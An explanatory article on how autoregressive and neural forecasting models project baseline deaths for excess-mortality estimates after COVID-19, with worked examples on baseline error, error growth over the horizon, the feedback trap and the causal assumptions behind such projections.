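# Can excess-mortality projections from autoregressive models be trusted after an unprecedented shock?

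## What is excess mortality, and what must a projection supply?

Excess mortality is the number of deaths observed in a population over a period minus the number expected had a shock not happened. A shock is an event that moves deaths far from their usual pattern, such as an influenza epidemic, a heat wave, a war or a pandemic. Epidemiologists use excess mortality when they cannot count an event's victims directly, or when they distrust the count. A statistical office can supply the observed number from death registrations, but nobody can observe the expected number, so researchers have to project it from earlier years.

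Suppose a country registers 105,000 deaths in the first year of a pandemic. An analyst fits a model to the five years before, called the reference period, and projects 100,000 deaths for the pandemic year. This projected number of expected deaths is the baseline. The excess is registered deaths minus the baseline, here 5,000. Dividing the excess by the baseline gives the P-score, here 5%. The baseline is only an estimate of deaths in the counterfactual, the year as it would have gone without the pandemic. The estimate can be wrong, and no later observation will show by how much.

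In symbols, with O for observed deaths and E for expected deaths:

excess = O − E

P-score = (O − E) / E

This notation is from *Quantifying and communicating the burden of COVID-19* (von Cube, Timsit and colleagues, 2021), which also shows why the ratio is useful. Its example has two populations, one of 100,000 people and the other of 500,000, each with 1,000 observed and 900 expected deaths. Excess deaths per head are five times as high in the smaller population, but the P-score is 11.1% in both because the shock raised deaths by the same proportion. The per-head figures differ only because 900 expected deaths are 0.9% of the smaller population and 0.18% of the larger. Similarly, by 13 June 2020 New York State outside New York City had 12,684 excess deaths and Massachusetts had 7,732, but the excess made up 31% of observed deaths in each.

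Von Cube and colleagues point out that nobody ever observes E, so every estimate of it rests on a strong, untestable assumption, roughly that the risk of dying would have continued as before if the virus had not spread. An analyst who cannot defend that assumption may still publish O − E, but it then describes only how deaths changed from earlier years and can't be read as the number of deaths the pandemic caused.

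### Why count deaths from all causes

Adding up the death certificates that name COVID-19 gives an unreliable death toll, as the World Health Organization (WHO), which compiles the global figures, explains in *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025). The count leaves out people who died untested, as well as additional deaths from other causes that occurred because hospitals were full or patients stayed away. It also depends on each country defining a COVID-19 death correctly. Judging deaths case by case does not solve the problem, since von Cube and colleagues note reports that such judgements were subjective, inconsistent and perhaps politically motivated. Much of the world also has little cause-of-death data. According to WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026), countries reported a cause for only about a third of the 61 million deaths of 2023,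 and only about a fifth had a meaningful cause code.

A count of deaths from all causes requires only that deaths be registered. It doesn't depend on testing or on how causes of death are certified, so it makes comparisons between countries fairer.

Excess mortality combines several effects in one total. WHO describes it as the deaths directly due to the virus, plus the deaths that came indirectly through strained health systems and disrupted societies, minus the deaths that the response to the pandemic averted. Lockdowns cut road deaths and seasonal influenza, and a few countries had fewer deaths than expected for that reason. Von Cube and colleagues also found that mortality among Germans under 65 fell below its usual level in the early months of 2020. An excess near zero is therefore compatible with many COVID-19 deaths, if other deaths fell by as much. The total also includes deaths from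 other shocks in the same year, such as a heat wave or a war, and WHO has to remove these separately before it attributes the rest to the pandemic. A total over a short period also misses mortality displacement, a later deficit of deaths because frail people died earlier than they otherwise would have.

### The scale of the pandemic's excess

WHO's *World health statistics 2026* estimates 22.1 million excess deaths worldwide from 2020 to 2023 (95% uncertainty interval 20.6 to 23.6 million). Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths over the same years. Global deaths were 6.2% above the baseline in 2020 and 17.9% above it in 2021, when the excess peaked at 10.4 million. By 2023 the excess had fallen to 3.3 million.

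For much of the world, both the observed and the expected deaths in these totals are estimates. More than 90% of high-income countries had usable all-cause data throughout the pandemic, but fewer than half of lower-middle-income countries and no low-income countries did. For countries without such data, WHO estimates the excess with a statistical model that applies relationships found in countries with good records, such as those between excess deaths and test positivity or income level.

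Excess mortality combines deaths directly due to the virus with indirect deaths, minus the deaths averted. *COVID-19 Drops Out of World's Top 10 Causes of Death* (Anderson, 2026) reports newer WHO figures for direct deaths of 5.3 million in 2020, 9.4 million in 2021 and 0.9 million in 2023. The 2020 figure is larger than that year's total excess of about 3.6 million (a P-score of 6.2% on a baseline of about 58 million). If both estimates are right, averted deaths outnumbered indirect deaths by well over a million in 2020.

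In 2023 the relation reverses, and excess deaths (3.3 million) exceed direct deaths (0.9 million) by 2.4 million. WHO's report from May attributed the further rise in the ratio of excess to reported deaths after 2022 increasingly to underreporting, but underreporting can hide only direct deaths, so it cannot explain this gap. The 2.4 million may be indirect deaths, or they may come from the baseline or from a mismatch between two separate estimation exercises. The published totals are not enough to tell which.

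### Ways of making a baseline

The simplest baseline takes the average of several pre-shock years, often five, as the expected number of deaths. If mortality was falling before the shock, this average is too high and the excess is underestimated; if deaths were rising, as they do in an ageing population, it is too low and the excess is overestimated. The result also depends on which years are included. For Germany, von Cube and colleagues rejected an average of 2016 to 2019 because influenza had killed many people in 2017 and 2018. They used 2016 alone, when influenza activity was as mild as in 2020.

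Seasonal regression is the oldest of the model-based methods. *Impact of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza on Emergency Department Visits*, an analysis of Canadian hospital data, credits the earliest statistical estimates of influenza's excess mortality to Serfling in 1963. Serfling fitted a yearly sine wave to weekly deaths from periods without influenza, extended it through the influenza season, and attributed the deaths above it to influenza. The result depends on which months the analyst treats as free of influenza. In *Determinants of Influenza Mortality Trends*, a study of American deaths from 1959 to 2016, defining summer as June to September gave the best fit. The method can also produce impossible results, such as a negative number of influenza deaths, when other causes follow a similar seasonal pattern.

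A spline is a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces joined end to end. Analysts use it to model the long-term trend, which it can follow through bends, and usually add a seasonal term. Beyond the last data point, the projection depends heavily on how freely the curve may bend there.

An autoregressive model predicts each value of a series from earlier values of the same series. To project several months ahead, it uses its own predictions in place of the missing observations. A learned forecaster is a neural network or other machine-learning model trained to predict a series. Training, rather than the analyst, determines most of how its predictions depend on past values.

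Whichever method the analyst picks, the task is the same, and *Statistical vs. Deep Learning Models for Estimating Substance Overdose Excess Mortality* (2025), a comparison of forecasting models on US overdose deaths, sets it out formally. The data are monthly deaths y(1) to y(T) from a stable period before the pandemic. The model must supply a projected value ŷ(T+h) for every month h after the data end, up to the last month of interest. The number h is the horizon. The excess in that month is

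Δ(h) = y(T+h) − ŷ(T+h)

and the excess for the whole period is the sum of these monthly differences. The projected value stands for the deaths expected if pre-pandemic trends had continued, which is a particular choice of counterfactual. The projection must also come with a prediction interval, a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability. Without one, a reader cannot distinguish a real excess from the ordinary scatter of monthly deaths.

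Serfling's problem was easier than this one partly because influenza recedes every summer, so he could fit his wave to ordinary months on both sides of each epidemic. There were no such months for several years after COVID-19 arrived, so a baseline for 2022 or 2023 has to be extrapolated from data that stop in 2019. Other publications may also reuse a baseline. The website Our World in Data, for instance, uses baselines by Ariel Karlinsky and Dmitry Kobak for its country charts, so any error in those baselines would carry over to the charts.

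### Why small baseline errors matter

In the earlier example, a country had 105,000 observed deaths and a baseline of 100,000, so its excess was 5,000. A forecast of national deaths that is off by 1% would ordinarily count as very good. But a 1% error in this baseline changes the excess by 20%, to 4,000 if expected deaths are 101,000 or to 6,000 if they are 99,000.

The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let E be the true expected number and let the analyst's baseline be E(1 + e), where e is the relative error. The estimated excess is then

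O − E(1 + e) = (O − E) − eE

so the error in the excess is −eE. Dividing by the true excess, O − E, gives −e / P, where P is the true P-score. Ignoring the sign:

relative error in the excess ≈ baseline error / P-score

With e = 1% and P = 5%, this gives the 20% above. The relation is exact if P is the true P-score, but it holds only roughly in practice because the analyst can only compute P from the same doubtful baseline. The minus sign means that a baseline that is too high makes the estimated excess too small. If e is larger than P, the estimated excess has the wrong sign.

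The same model can therefore be good enough for one shock and useless for another. In 2021, global deaths were 17.9% above the baseline, so a 1% baseline error would have moved WHO's excess estimate by about 6%. In 2023, the excess of 3.3 million was a little under 6% of expected deaths, so the same error would have moved the estimate by about 17%. WHO's uncertainty intervals also widen relative to the estimates, from about 7% either side in 2021 (9.6 to 11.1 million) to about 24% in 2023 (2.5 to 4.1 million), although they are nearly equally wide in absolute numbers. Direct COVID-19 deaths do not account for 2.4 million of the excess deaths in 2023, and a baseline about 4% too low would produce all of them. That is not evidence that WHO's baseline was too low, but 2023 is four years past the last pre-pandemic data, and projection errors tend to grow with the horizon.

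A revision to population estimates shifted New Zealand's baseline by about 1%, with no change of model. Plank, Senanayake and Lyon (2025), in *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand*, had first estimated 1,040 excess deaths for 2020 to 2023, a P-score of 0.7% (95% interval −0.8% to 2.0%). The national statistics office then revised its population estimates in light of the 2023 census, cutting the June 2023 figure by 44,500 people, or 0.9%. The cut fell mostly on older age groups, with the largest percentage reduction among people over 90, so the number of expected deaths fell. When Plank and colleagues ran the same code on the same death records with the new population figures, the estimate rose to 2,849 excess deaths, a P-score of 2.0% (95% interval 0.5% to 3.3%).

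The baseline had dropped by some 1,800 deaths, about 1.3%, and the excess had nearly tripled. The first interval included zero, so the data were compatible with no excess, but the second interval does not include zero. Plank and colleagues point out that their main conclusion still holds, because many comparable countries had an excess close to 10% and New Zealand's is still far lower. By the same rule, the estimates for those countries are less sensitive to the baseline, since a 1.3% revision would have changed an excess of 10% by only about an eighth.

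## How does an autoregressive model project deaths, and how fast does its error grow?

The simplest autoregressive model, AR(1), predicts this month's deaths from last month's alone:

y(t) − μ = φ(y(t−1) − μ) + ε(t)

Here μ is the long-run monthly average, φ (phi) is a coefficient estimated from the reference period, and ε(t) is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If φ = 0.8 and one month has 500 deaths above average, the model projects about 400 above average for the next month. The 1 in AR(1) is the number of earlier months in the equation, so an AR(2) model has two, each with its own coefficient. When φ is between −1 and 1, the series is stationary, meaning that it keeps returning to μ and its spread stays the same over time.

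Take a country that averages 6,000 deaths a month, with φ = 0.8, and suppose that 6,500 people died in the last month before a pandemic. The projection for the first pandemic month is 6,000 + 0.8 × 500 = 6,400. The second month's projection needs a value for the first month. The registered deaths of that month already include the pandemic's effect, so the analyst puts in the projected 6,400 instead and gets 6,320. The third month comes out at 6,256. Hitchcock, in *Forecasting*, a set of university lecture slides, repeats the substitution until only the last observation is left:

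ŷ(T+h) = μ + φ^h (y(T) − μ)

The initial 500 extra deaths shrink by a fifth each month, leaving 34 after a year and practically none after four. So from the second year on, the baseline is almost exactly μ, whatever happened in the final months before the pandemic.

### From AR(1) to SARIMA

National death counts usually peak in winter and, in an ageing population, climb from year to year, so they don't behave like an AR(1) series. Differencing handles the climb by modelling the change from one month to the next, y(t) − y(t−1), instead of the level. If those changes are purely random error, the series is a random walk, which is AR(1) with φ = 1 and has no average to return to. A moving-average term adds a fraction θ (theta) of last month's random error to this month's prediction, so part of a surprise carries over for one month and then disappears. An ARIMA(p,d,q) model has p autoregressive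 terms, d rounds of differencing and q moving-average terms.

Seasonal terms repeat the same three operations at a lag of twelve months. Penn State's online statistics lesson *Seasonal Models* uses sales of cooling fans as an example. A seasonal autoregressive term predicts this August's sales from last August's, and a seasonal difference subtracts last August's sales from this August's. In SARIMA(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)12, P, D and Q count the seasonal terms, and 12 is the length of the season in months.

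The ordinary and seasonal parts multiply, which produces a lag that a newcomer would not expect. Writing z for the deviation from the average, SARIMA(1,0,0)(1,0,0)12 works out as

z(t) = φ z(t−1) + Φ z(t−12) − φΦ z(t−13) + ε(t)

The value from 13 months ago already affects last month's value through the seasonal term. The negative coefficient at lag 13 keeps the model from counting it twice.

For US overdose deaths, the comparison in *Statistical vs. Deep Learning Models for Estimating Substance Overdose Excess Mortality* settled on SARIMA(1,0,0)(1,1,1)12. The easiest way to read this is to let w(t) = y(t) − y(t−12) stand for the year-on-year change. Leaving out any constant, the model is

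w(t) = φ w(t−1) + Φ w(t−12) − φΦ w(t−13) + ε(t) + Θ ε(t−12)

The model predicts the year-on-year change in each month's deaths, mainly from the previous month's year-on-year change. The analyst then adds the predicted change to the number of deaths twelve months earlier. From the second projected year onwards, that earlier number is itself a projection.

### Flat, repeating or climbing

The shape of a projection after a few years depends largely on the total number of differences, d + D, and on whether the equation contains a constant. R-bloggers' *Constants and ARIMA models in R* lists the long-run outcomes for non-seasonal models and applies the same rules to seasonal ones, using d + D as the number of differences.

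| Differences (d + D) | No constant | With a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | goes to zero | returns to the average of the data |
| 1 | levels off near the last observations, or repeats the last seasonal pattern if the difference is seasonal | climbs or falls in a straight line, at the average past rate |
| 2 | follows a straight line set by the last observations | follows a quadratic curve |

The constant in a once-differenced model is called drift. Penn State's lesson fits a SARIMA(1,0,0)(0,1,1)12 model to the Colorado River's monthly flow and projects it for 24 months. The second year nearly repeats the first, but each month is a little lower (the peak falls from 3.533 to 3.519) because the fitted constant is −0.0011 a month.

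The constant was negligible for the river, but it would matter for deaths. Suppose the example country registered 72,000 deaths in its last year before the pandemic, with 240 more deaths each month than in the same month a year earlier, and that this rise continues for four years without a pandemic. Over those four years, 316,800 people die. A model with one seasonal difference, a constant and no other terms projects exactly that number. Without the constant, the same model projects 72,000 deaths every year, or 288,000 in all, so the analyst reports 28,800 excess deaths, a P-score of 10%, even though there was no pandemic.

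An analyst can make this choice without noticing. In the statistical language R, the basic arima command leaves the constant out when the user asks for ordinary differencing, while the automatic version keeps it if that improves a penalised measure of fit. Hitchcock advises checking whether the constant differs significantly from zero, but five years of data is often too little for that check. In a random walk with σ = 200, the standard error of a drift estimated from 60 monthly changes is 200/√60, or about 26 deaths a month. The rise in the example is 20 a month, so the test would usually fail to detect it, and an analyst who then dropped the constant would get the false excess.

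### Neural networks run the same loop

Recurrent networks and Transformers replace the linear equation with a more flexible function, but many of them still make long projections by substituting their own predictions for months not yet observed. A recurrent network such as an LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a window of past months one by one and outputs the next month. A Transformer compares all the months in the window at once and averages them with weights computed from the window itself, a mechanism called attention. Chen and Wang (2026) explain in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* that a linear autoregression applies fixed coefficients to every window, while attention can weight the same lags differently in a seasonal stretch and in a trending one.

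The LSTM in the overdose comparison predicted each month from the previous five. For the first projected month, all five inputs were observed deaths. From the sixth month through month 48, all five were the network's own predictions. The Transformer and the Seq2Seq network (one network encodes the past, another generates the future) also produced their outputs one at a time in this way. Observed deaths affect the later years of such a projection only through the fitted weights and the first few predictions.

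Some networks predict several steps at a time and feed each block of predictions back in as input. *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that their error, relative to the same procedure given true values at every step, grows with the number of blocks. Direct forecasting instead predicts every month of the horizon from observed data alone.

### How the error grows with the horizon

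Even a perfectly specified model has forecast error, because future random errors are unknowable. In an AR(1) model the error of the projection h months ahead is

ε(T+h) + φ ε(T+h−1) + φ² ε(T+h−2) + … + φ^(h−1) ε(T+1)

The most recent random error counts in full, and older ones have partly faded. Since the random errors are independent, their variances add:

variance at horizon h = σ²(1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ^(2(h−1))) = σ²(1 − φ^(2h)) / (1 − φ²)

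As h grows, φ^(2h) goes to zero and the variance levels off at σ²/(1 − φ²). In a random walk, every past error counts in full, so the variance is σ²h and grows without limit.

An excess-mortality study usually reports a total over many months, and the error of the total behaves differently from the error of one month. Menchetti, Cipollini and Mealli (2021), in *Estimating the Causal Effect of an Intervention in a Time Series Setting*, give the formula for ARIMA models in general. For AR(1) and a total over H months it reduces to

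variance of the total = σ² × the sum, for m from 1 to H, of (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1))²

A random error in the first month shifts the following months in the same direction, and the total includes all of these shifts. Errors in neighbouring months therefore add up more often than they cancel.

The table applies the formulas with σ = 200 deaths a month and gives standard errors, the square roots of the variances. The middle row, φ = 0.95, is a series that returns to its average, but slowly.

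| Model | Month 1 | Month 12 | Month 48 | Total, 12 months | Total, 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), φ = 0.8 | 200 | 333 | 333 | 2,500 | 6,500 |
| AR(1), φ = 0.95 | 200 | 539 | 638 | 4,200 | 18,900 |
| Random walk | 200 | 693 | 1,386 | 5,100 | 39,000 |

The total has a standard error of 6,500, but it would be about 2,300 if the 48 monthly errors in the first row were independent.

All three models are equally accurate one month ahead, so a test of one-month forecasts would not distinguish them. After four years, the random walk's standard error for the total is six times that of the AR(1) model with φ = 0.8. In the country with 6,000 deaths a month, the four-year baseline is 288,000, and the standard errors are 39,000 for the random walk and 6,500 for the AR(1) model. A pandemic that raised deaths by 10% would add 28,800, which is more than four standard errors under the AR(1)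 model but less than one under the random walk.

Published intervals can also be wide enough to matter. The overdose study cites an earlier SARIMA analysis by Chandra and colleagues that estimated over 25,000 excess overdose deaths during the pandemic, with an interval from 2,800 to 48,500. For its own neural networks, the overdose study used a margin of constant width based on their 2019 errors. The margin is the same for January 2020 and December 2023, so it cannot reflect any growth in error with the horizon.

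The decision to difference a series therefore needs care. *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, which describes a widely used R package for choosing ARIMA models, recommends as few differences as possible because unnecessary ones harm the forecasts and widen the intervals, though it notes that some statisticians disagree. Its procedure tests for each difference in turn, since the usual fit criterion can't compare models with different numbers of differences. Too little differencing can also harm forecasts, because a stationary model without a trend term will pull a rising series back towards its old average.

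*Leaky-integrator reconstruction* (Yang, 2026) measured how forecast errors grow in neural networks, using series such as electricity load, weather, traffic and share prices. When the networks predicted changes, which were then added up to get levels, the error grew roughly as the square root of the horizon, the random-walk rate, in every architecture. When they predicted levels directly, it mostly grew far more slowly. At 336 steps, networks that predicted one change at a time had larger errors than the square-root rule predicts. Seven nonlinear networks had average errors of 1.6 to 3.8 standard deviations of the training data, compared with 0.80 for a linear autoregression.

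Yang also traced the error to adding up small biased changes. Feeding the networks true past values at each step did not help, as the error was 2.3 that way and 1.8 with the networks' own predictions. Yang's remedy is to let older predicted changes fade when summing them, which cut the 336-step error by 43% to 75% in those seven networks. It would work poorly for deaths that really are rising, because it also fades the true rise and flattens the baseline, as in the example of the missing constant. The gain was only about 3% at 24 steps and 23% at 96, so a 48-month projection lies in the range where the problem is still fairly mild, though none of Yang's series were deaths.

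Direct forecasting is not always better. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts*, a 2026 paper on a neural network for counts such as cases of amebiasis, an intestinal infection, gives a mathematical bound on the recursive forecast's error, which grows at most in proportion to the square root of the horizon. In the paper's development experiments, a direct version of the network did worse than the recursive one at every horizon. Recursion also has a practical advantage for excess mortality. An analyst can simulate many complete future paths, add up the deaths along each, and use the totals to form an interval for total deaths. Separate intervals for 48 individual months don't show how the monthly errors are correlated.

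### Errors that the formulas leave out

Hitchcock's formulas assume that the analyst knows μ, φ and σ exactly. He notes that this is never true in practice, though the estimates should be close when the sample is large. A five-year reference period has only 60 monthly observations.

In the AR(1) model with φ = 0.8, the average of 60 months estimates μ with a standard error of about 124 deaths a month. The projection soon settles at this estimated average, so the same error recurs nearly every month and contributes about 5,500 deaths to the standard error of the 48-month total. Combined with the 6,500 from future random errors, this gives about 8,500. In the random walk with drift, the estimated drift has a standard error of 26 deaths a month, which adds up to about 1,240 by month 48 and raises the standard error for that month from 1,386 to about 1,860. In both models, including the estimation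 error makes the margin roughly a third wider than the formula gives.

If φ and its estimate are both below 1, the projection error caused by misestimating φ dies out over a long horizon, because the starting value loses its influence under either coefficient. If the analyst uses 0.85 in place of 0.8 and the last observed month was 500 deaths above average, the projection is at most 58 deaths too high, in month five, and less than one too high in month 48. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) warns that even a slight bias in the estimated coefficient makes a recursive forecast diverge exponentially over a long horizon, more so with daily than with monthly data, but this holds only if the estimate exceeds 1. An error in φ affects the interval more, because the standard error of the four-year total is nearly three times as large with φ = 0.95 as with φ = 0.8.

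Choosing the model adds further uncertainty. Free Range Stats' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) explains that standard intervals account only for the random errors, and that no simple method exists for adding the uncertainty about how many differences and lagged terms to include. In the overdose comparison, each of the six SARIMA orders could be 0, 1 or 2, which makes 729 candidate models, and the one with the smallest error in the twelve months of 2019 was selected. The standard formula computes that model's interval as if it had been the only candidate.

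*Prediction intervals too narrow*, on R-bloggers, reports that 95% prediction intervals from exponential smoothing contained between 71% and 87% of later observations. Exponential smoothing is a related family of models that gives recent observations the most weight. Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998) similarly notes that models often forecast new data less accurately than their fit to old data would suggest. The formula's standard error is therefore best treated as a minimum, even if the old process would have continued.

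### The feedback trap

To project a baseline for the pandemic years, an autoregressive model should use its own earlier projections as inputs, even when complete death records are available. One-month-ahead predictions based on the recorded deaths follow the data closely and look far more accurate, but they are useless as a baseline because they include the effect of the shock.

Suppose a pandemic adds exactly 300 deaths every month to the AR(1) series with φ = 0.8, with no random errors. The first month's prediction uses pre-pandemic deaths, so the estimated excess is correct at 300. The second month's prediction uses the first month's registered deaths, which include 300 pandemic deaths. This raises the prediction by 0.8 × 300 = 240 and reduces the estimated excess to 60, where it stays every month after that. Over four years, the estimated excess totals 3,120 deaths, compared with a true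 excess of 14,400.

When the pandemic stops, the error changes sign. The first normal month follows a month with 300 extra deaths, so the model projects 240 extra deaths that do not occur, and the analyst records a deficit of 240. That deficit would look just like mortality displacement, although no deaths in the example were brought forward from later months.

The lags in the model determine how much of the shock disappears. With one lag, the share of a constant shock that remains visible after the first month is 1 − φ, so a random walk shows the full excess for one month and none afterwards. A model that projects each month as a repeat of the same month of the previous year shows the full 300 for twelve months. In the thirteenth month, the previous year's figure includes the pandemic, so the excess drops to zero.

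Neural networks have the same problem if their input window slides forward over pandemic data, even when their weights come entirely from earlier years. Keeping the shock out of a projection therefore requires excluding post-shock data from both the fitting and the inputs. Menchetti and colleagues do this by estimating the ARIMA model on data from before the intervention and forecasting the whole later period from that point. The overdose study likewise withheld 2020 to 2023 from training and tuning, and its LSTM used its own predictions as inputs throughout those years. Because no later observation corrects these projections, their error grows as shown in the table above.

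## Does a shock absent from the training data invalidate the projection?

A model fitted to deaths from 2015 to 2019 contains no information about a pandemic, so it would have forecast the deaths of April 2020 badly. Economists have had the same problem with wars. In 1947 Lawrence Klein asked whether an econometrician could forecast wartime employment from "equations of peacetime behavior patterns", and *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) cites his question as an early warning that past relationships can stop holding. The peacetime equations are a poor guide to wartime employment, but they are the natural choice for estimating what employment would have been without the war, which is the figure needed to measure the war's effect.

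A projection of deaths without the pandemic depends on ageing, winters and slow trends in chronic disease, and five ordinary years of death records contain a good deal of information about these. The records contain no information about how fast the virus spreads or whom it kills, but that matters for forecasting deaths during the pandemic, which is a different task.

The inputs also differ. A baseline model uses its own earlier projections as inputs, and these are ordinary monthly totals for the country. If the analyst in the earlier AR(1) example instead entered a pandemic month with 9,000 registered deaths, the model would apply its coefficient outside its training distribution, the range of conditions in the data it was fitted to.

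The absence of a comparable shock from the training data therefore doesn't invalidate the baseline, and is necessary to avoid the feedback trap. But the baseline also assumes that ordinary mortality would have continued as usual without the shock, which is harder to defend than it sounds.

### Two outcomes, one of them unobservable

Let D1 be a country's deaths in a given month with the pandemic, and D0 the deaths it would have had without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, and the effect of the pandemic is D1 − D0. Only one of D1 and D0 can happen, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". His example is a pupil who cannot spend the same year in both a new arithmetic programme and the old one. In an excess-mortality study, the registered deaths are D1 and the baseline is an estimate of D0.

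Holland describes two ways around the problem, both of which need assumptions that usually can't be tested. One compares the averages of many exposed and unexposed units, and works best when exposure is random. The other assumes that things would have stayed the same without the exposure, which Holland calls temporal stability. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on concludes that the switch turned it on, because the room was dark a moment before and would presumably have stayed dark. The conclusion would be much weaker if the light had been going on and off by itself.

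A death series for one country covers a single pandemic, so without an unaffected country for comparison, the analyst has to assume that something about the series is stable. Because the level of monthly deaths varies even without a shock, an autoregressive baseline assumes that the relationship between each month's deaths and those of earlier months stays the same.

### The assumptions of C-ARIMA, tested against a pandemic

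*Combining counterfactual outcomes and ARIMA models for policy evaluation* (Menchetti, Cipollini and Mealli, 2023), the published version of a 2021 paper, introduces C-ARIMA, or causal ARIMA, which puts ARIMA models into this framework. A forecast made only from pre-intervention data stands in for what would have happened without the intervention, which nobody can observe. *Let's roll back! The challenging task of regulating temporary contracts* (Fiaschi and Tealdi, 2024) uses C-ARIMA to study a 2018 Italian law that restricted temporary jobs. The law applied everywhere at once, so there was no untreated group. The paper lists five conditions that the method requires, and a pandemic meets some of them much better than others.

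All units must come under a single intervention at the same time, and it must persist, so that there are only two potential outcomes. If each of 48 months could be either a pandemic month or a normal one, there would be 2^48 possible histories, each with its own number of deaths. The Italian law fits this condition well, but COVID-19 came in waves, and governments imposed and lifted restrictions and introduced vaccines along the way. An analyst can still treat the pandemic and everything people did about it as one intervention, which matches WHO's definition of excess mortality, but the estimate then cannot show what vaccines or any particular lockdown contributed.

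The condition that nobody anticipated the intervention is the easiest to meet for a pandemic, because a future pandemic could not have affected deaths in 2018. Fiaschi and Tealdi had to argue that the reform they studied met it, pointing out that no party had announced the reform before the 2018 election and that the new government presented it within about a month of taking office. For the pandemic, the doubtful period is early 2020, when hospitals and the public were already reacting in some places. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, recommend ending the pre-shock data at the last period in which people could not yet have responded. Stopping at December 2019 loses very little data.

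C-ARIMA also requires no interference, meaning that a unit's outcome depends only on its own exposure. Infectious disease violates this condition. Celli and colleagues work out what the method can still estimate in that case. A forecast from pre-shock data estimates the deaths a region would have had with no epidemic there or elsewhere. Subtracting it from observed deaths gives the total effect, and the analyst does not need to know which regions affected which. But the forecast cannot estimate the deaths a region would have had if it had escaped the virus while its neighbours had not, so it cannot separate local effects from imported ones.

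Celli and colleagues mention that during COVID-19, areas short of intensive-care beds sent patients to hospitals elsewhere. Suppose region A sends 100 patients to region B, 30 of them die there, and the registry counts deaths by place of occurrence. The excess in B then includes 30 deaths from A's epidemic, and A's excess is 30 lower than it would be if the registry used place of residence. The national total is the same either way, so a national excess is much more reliable than a ranking of regions.

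If the model includes other series as predictors, the shock must not affect them. Temperature meets this condition, but unemployment would not in a model of overdose deaths, because the pandemic raised unemployment and the model would count part of the pandemic's effect as expected deaths. Population, which the New Zealand baseline of Plank and colleagues depends on, is less clear-cut, because a pandemic can change it through deaths and, where a country closes its border, through migration. A purely autoregressive model has no such predictors and avoids the problem.

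The last condition, conditional stationarity, is that the model fitted before the intervention still describes how deaths would have behaved afterwards had there been no intervention. Despite its name, the condition does not require deaths to keep returning to a fixed average.

### The old process would have continued

Celli and colleagues call their version of this condition structural stability, which assumes there was no break that would have altered the series regardless of the intervention. For a pandemic, this means that the old process would have continued and that nothing else affecting deaths began at the same time. A regime shift, a lasting change in the process that generates a series, can make either assumption false. The trend might have changed anyway, which is a real concern for US overdose deaths because they were already rising before the pandemic. Or a new drug, a new hazard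 or a change in registration might have been introduced during the same years.

The difficulty is clear when observed deaths are split into parts:

O(t) = C(t) + S(t) + B(t)

Here C(t) is the old process continued, S(t) is the effect of the shock, and B(t) is the effect of an unrelated change. The true counterfactual is C + B, since the unrelated change would have happened without the shock. The model can project only C, with some error, so the estimated excess is

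O(t) − Ĉ(t) = S(t) + B(t) + (C(t) − Ĉ(t))

An analyst who wants S can observe only the sum of all three terms. The death register would be the same if S were 300 and B zero as if S were 100 and B 200.

Suppose an unrelated change in the country with 6,000 deaths a month adds 200 deaths a month from month 6 of the projection through month 48. Over those 43 months, the analyst wrongly attributes 8,600 deaths to the shock. If the shock caused 28,800 deaths over the four years, a P-score of 10%, the estimate is 37,400, which is 30% too high. If the shock caused 5,760, a P-score of 2%, the estimate is two and a half times the true number. If the change instead lowered deaths by 200 a month, the estimate in the second case would be a deficit.

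The prediction interval would do little to expose an error of 8,600, which is only about 1.3 standard errors. The standard error for the four-year total was 6,500 under the AR(1) model with φ = 0.8. The monthly pattern may help a little, since an excess that stays at 200 a month after the waves have passed might make an analyst suspicious. But lasting damage to health or health care from the pandemic could produce the same pattern.

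Fiaschi and Tealdi discuss the resulting trade-off. A reform may need a long horizon to show its full effect, but a longer horizon is more likely to include some other event. They argue that Italy had no other significant labour-market reform or intervention until the pandemic, and their analysis covers the years up to 2019. Extending it further would have brought in COVID-19 as an unrelated shock. A study of the pandemic's effect through 2023 has no comparable period free of other significant events.

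### Which changes do the damage

Castle and colleagues show that the main cause of forecast failure, meaning forecasts much worse than the model's past accuracy suggested, is a shift in the long-run mean. Even if a forecaster has found the exact process behind the data, a later shift in the mean makes her forecasts wrong in the same direction period after period until she updates her estimate of the mean. A change in the other coefficients that leaves the mean unchanged makes forecasts less precise but does not bias them. Leaving relevant variables out of the model does not bias them either, as long as the series remains stationary.

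In the AR(1) model, if φ drops from 0.8 to 0.6 after the reference period and μ stays at 6,000, both the projection and the counterfactual settle at 6,000. If μ rises to 6,200 and φ stays the same, the projection still settles at 6,000 and is too low by almost 200 every month. Castle and colleagues note that a shift in μ usually appears gradually in dynamic series. With φ = 0.8, a shift of 200 at month 6 would raise deaths by 40 in that month, by 72 in the next, and then gradually towards 200. By month 48 the false excess would total about 7,800, instead of 8,600 if the full shift appeared at once. It would also be harder to notice because there would be no sudden step.

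Forecasters can adjust for such a shock with methods such as intercept correction, which adds recent forecast errors to the next forecast, and differencing, which ties the forecast to the latest level instead of an old average. Castle and colleagues find that these methods can prevent long runs of errors in one direction, but increase variance. Both methods use observations from after the break, which brings back the feedback trap in an excess-mortality study. Refining the correction cannot avoid this, because the forecast error it is meant to remove is the quantity the analyst is trying to measure.

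The repairs can help only with breaks that happened before the shock. Suppose monthly deaths rose permanently by 200 at the start of the last 12 months of a 60-month reference period. The 60-month average rises by only 40, so an AR(1) projection with φ = 0.8 drifts down to 160 below the new level and produces about 7,000 false excess deaths over four years. A random walk avoids this bias because it starts from the new level, but its standard error for the four-year total was six times as large as the AR(1) model's.

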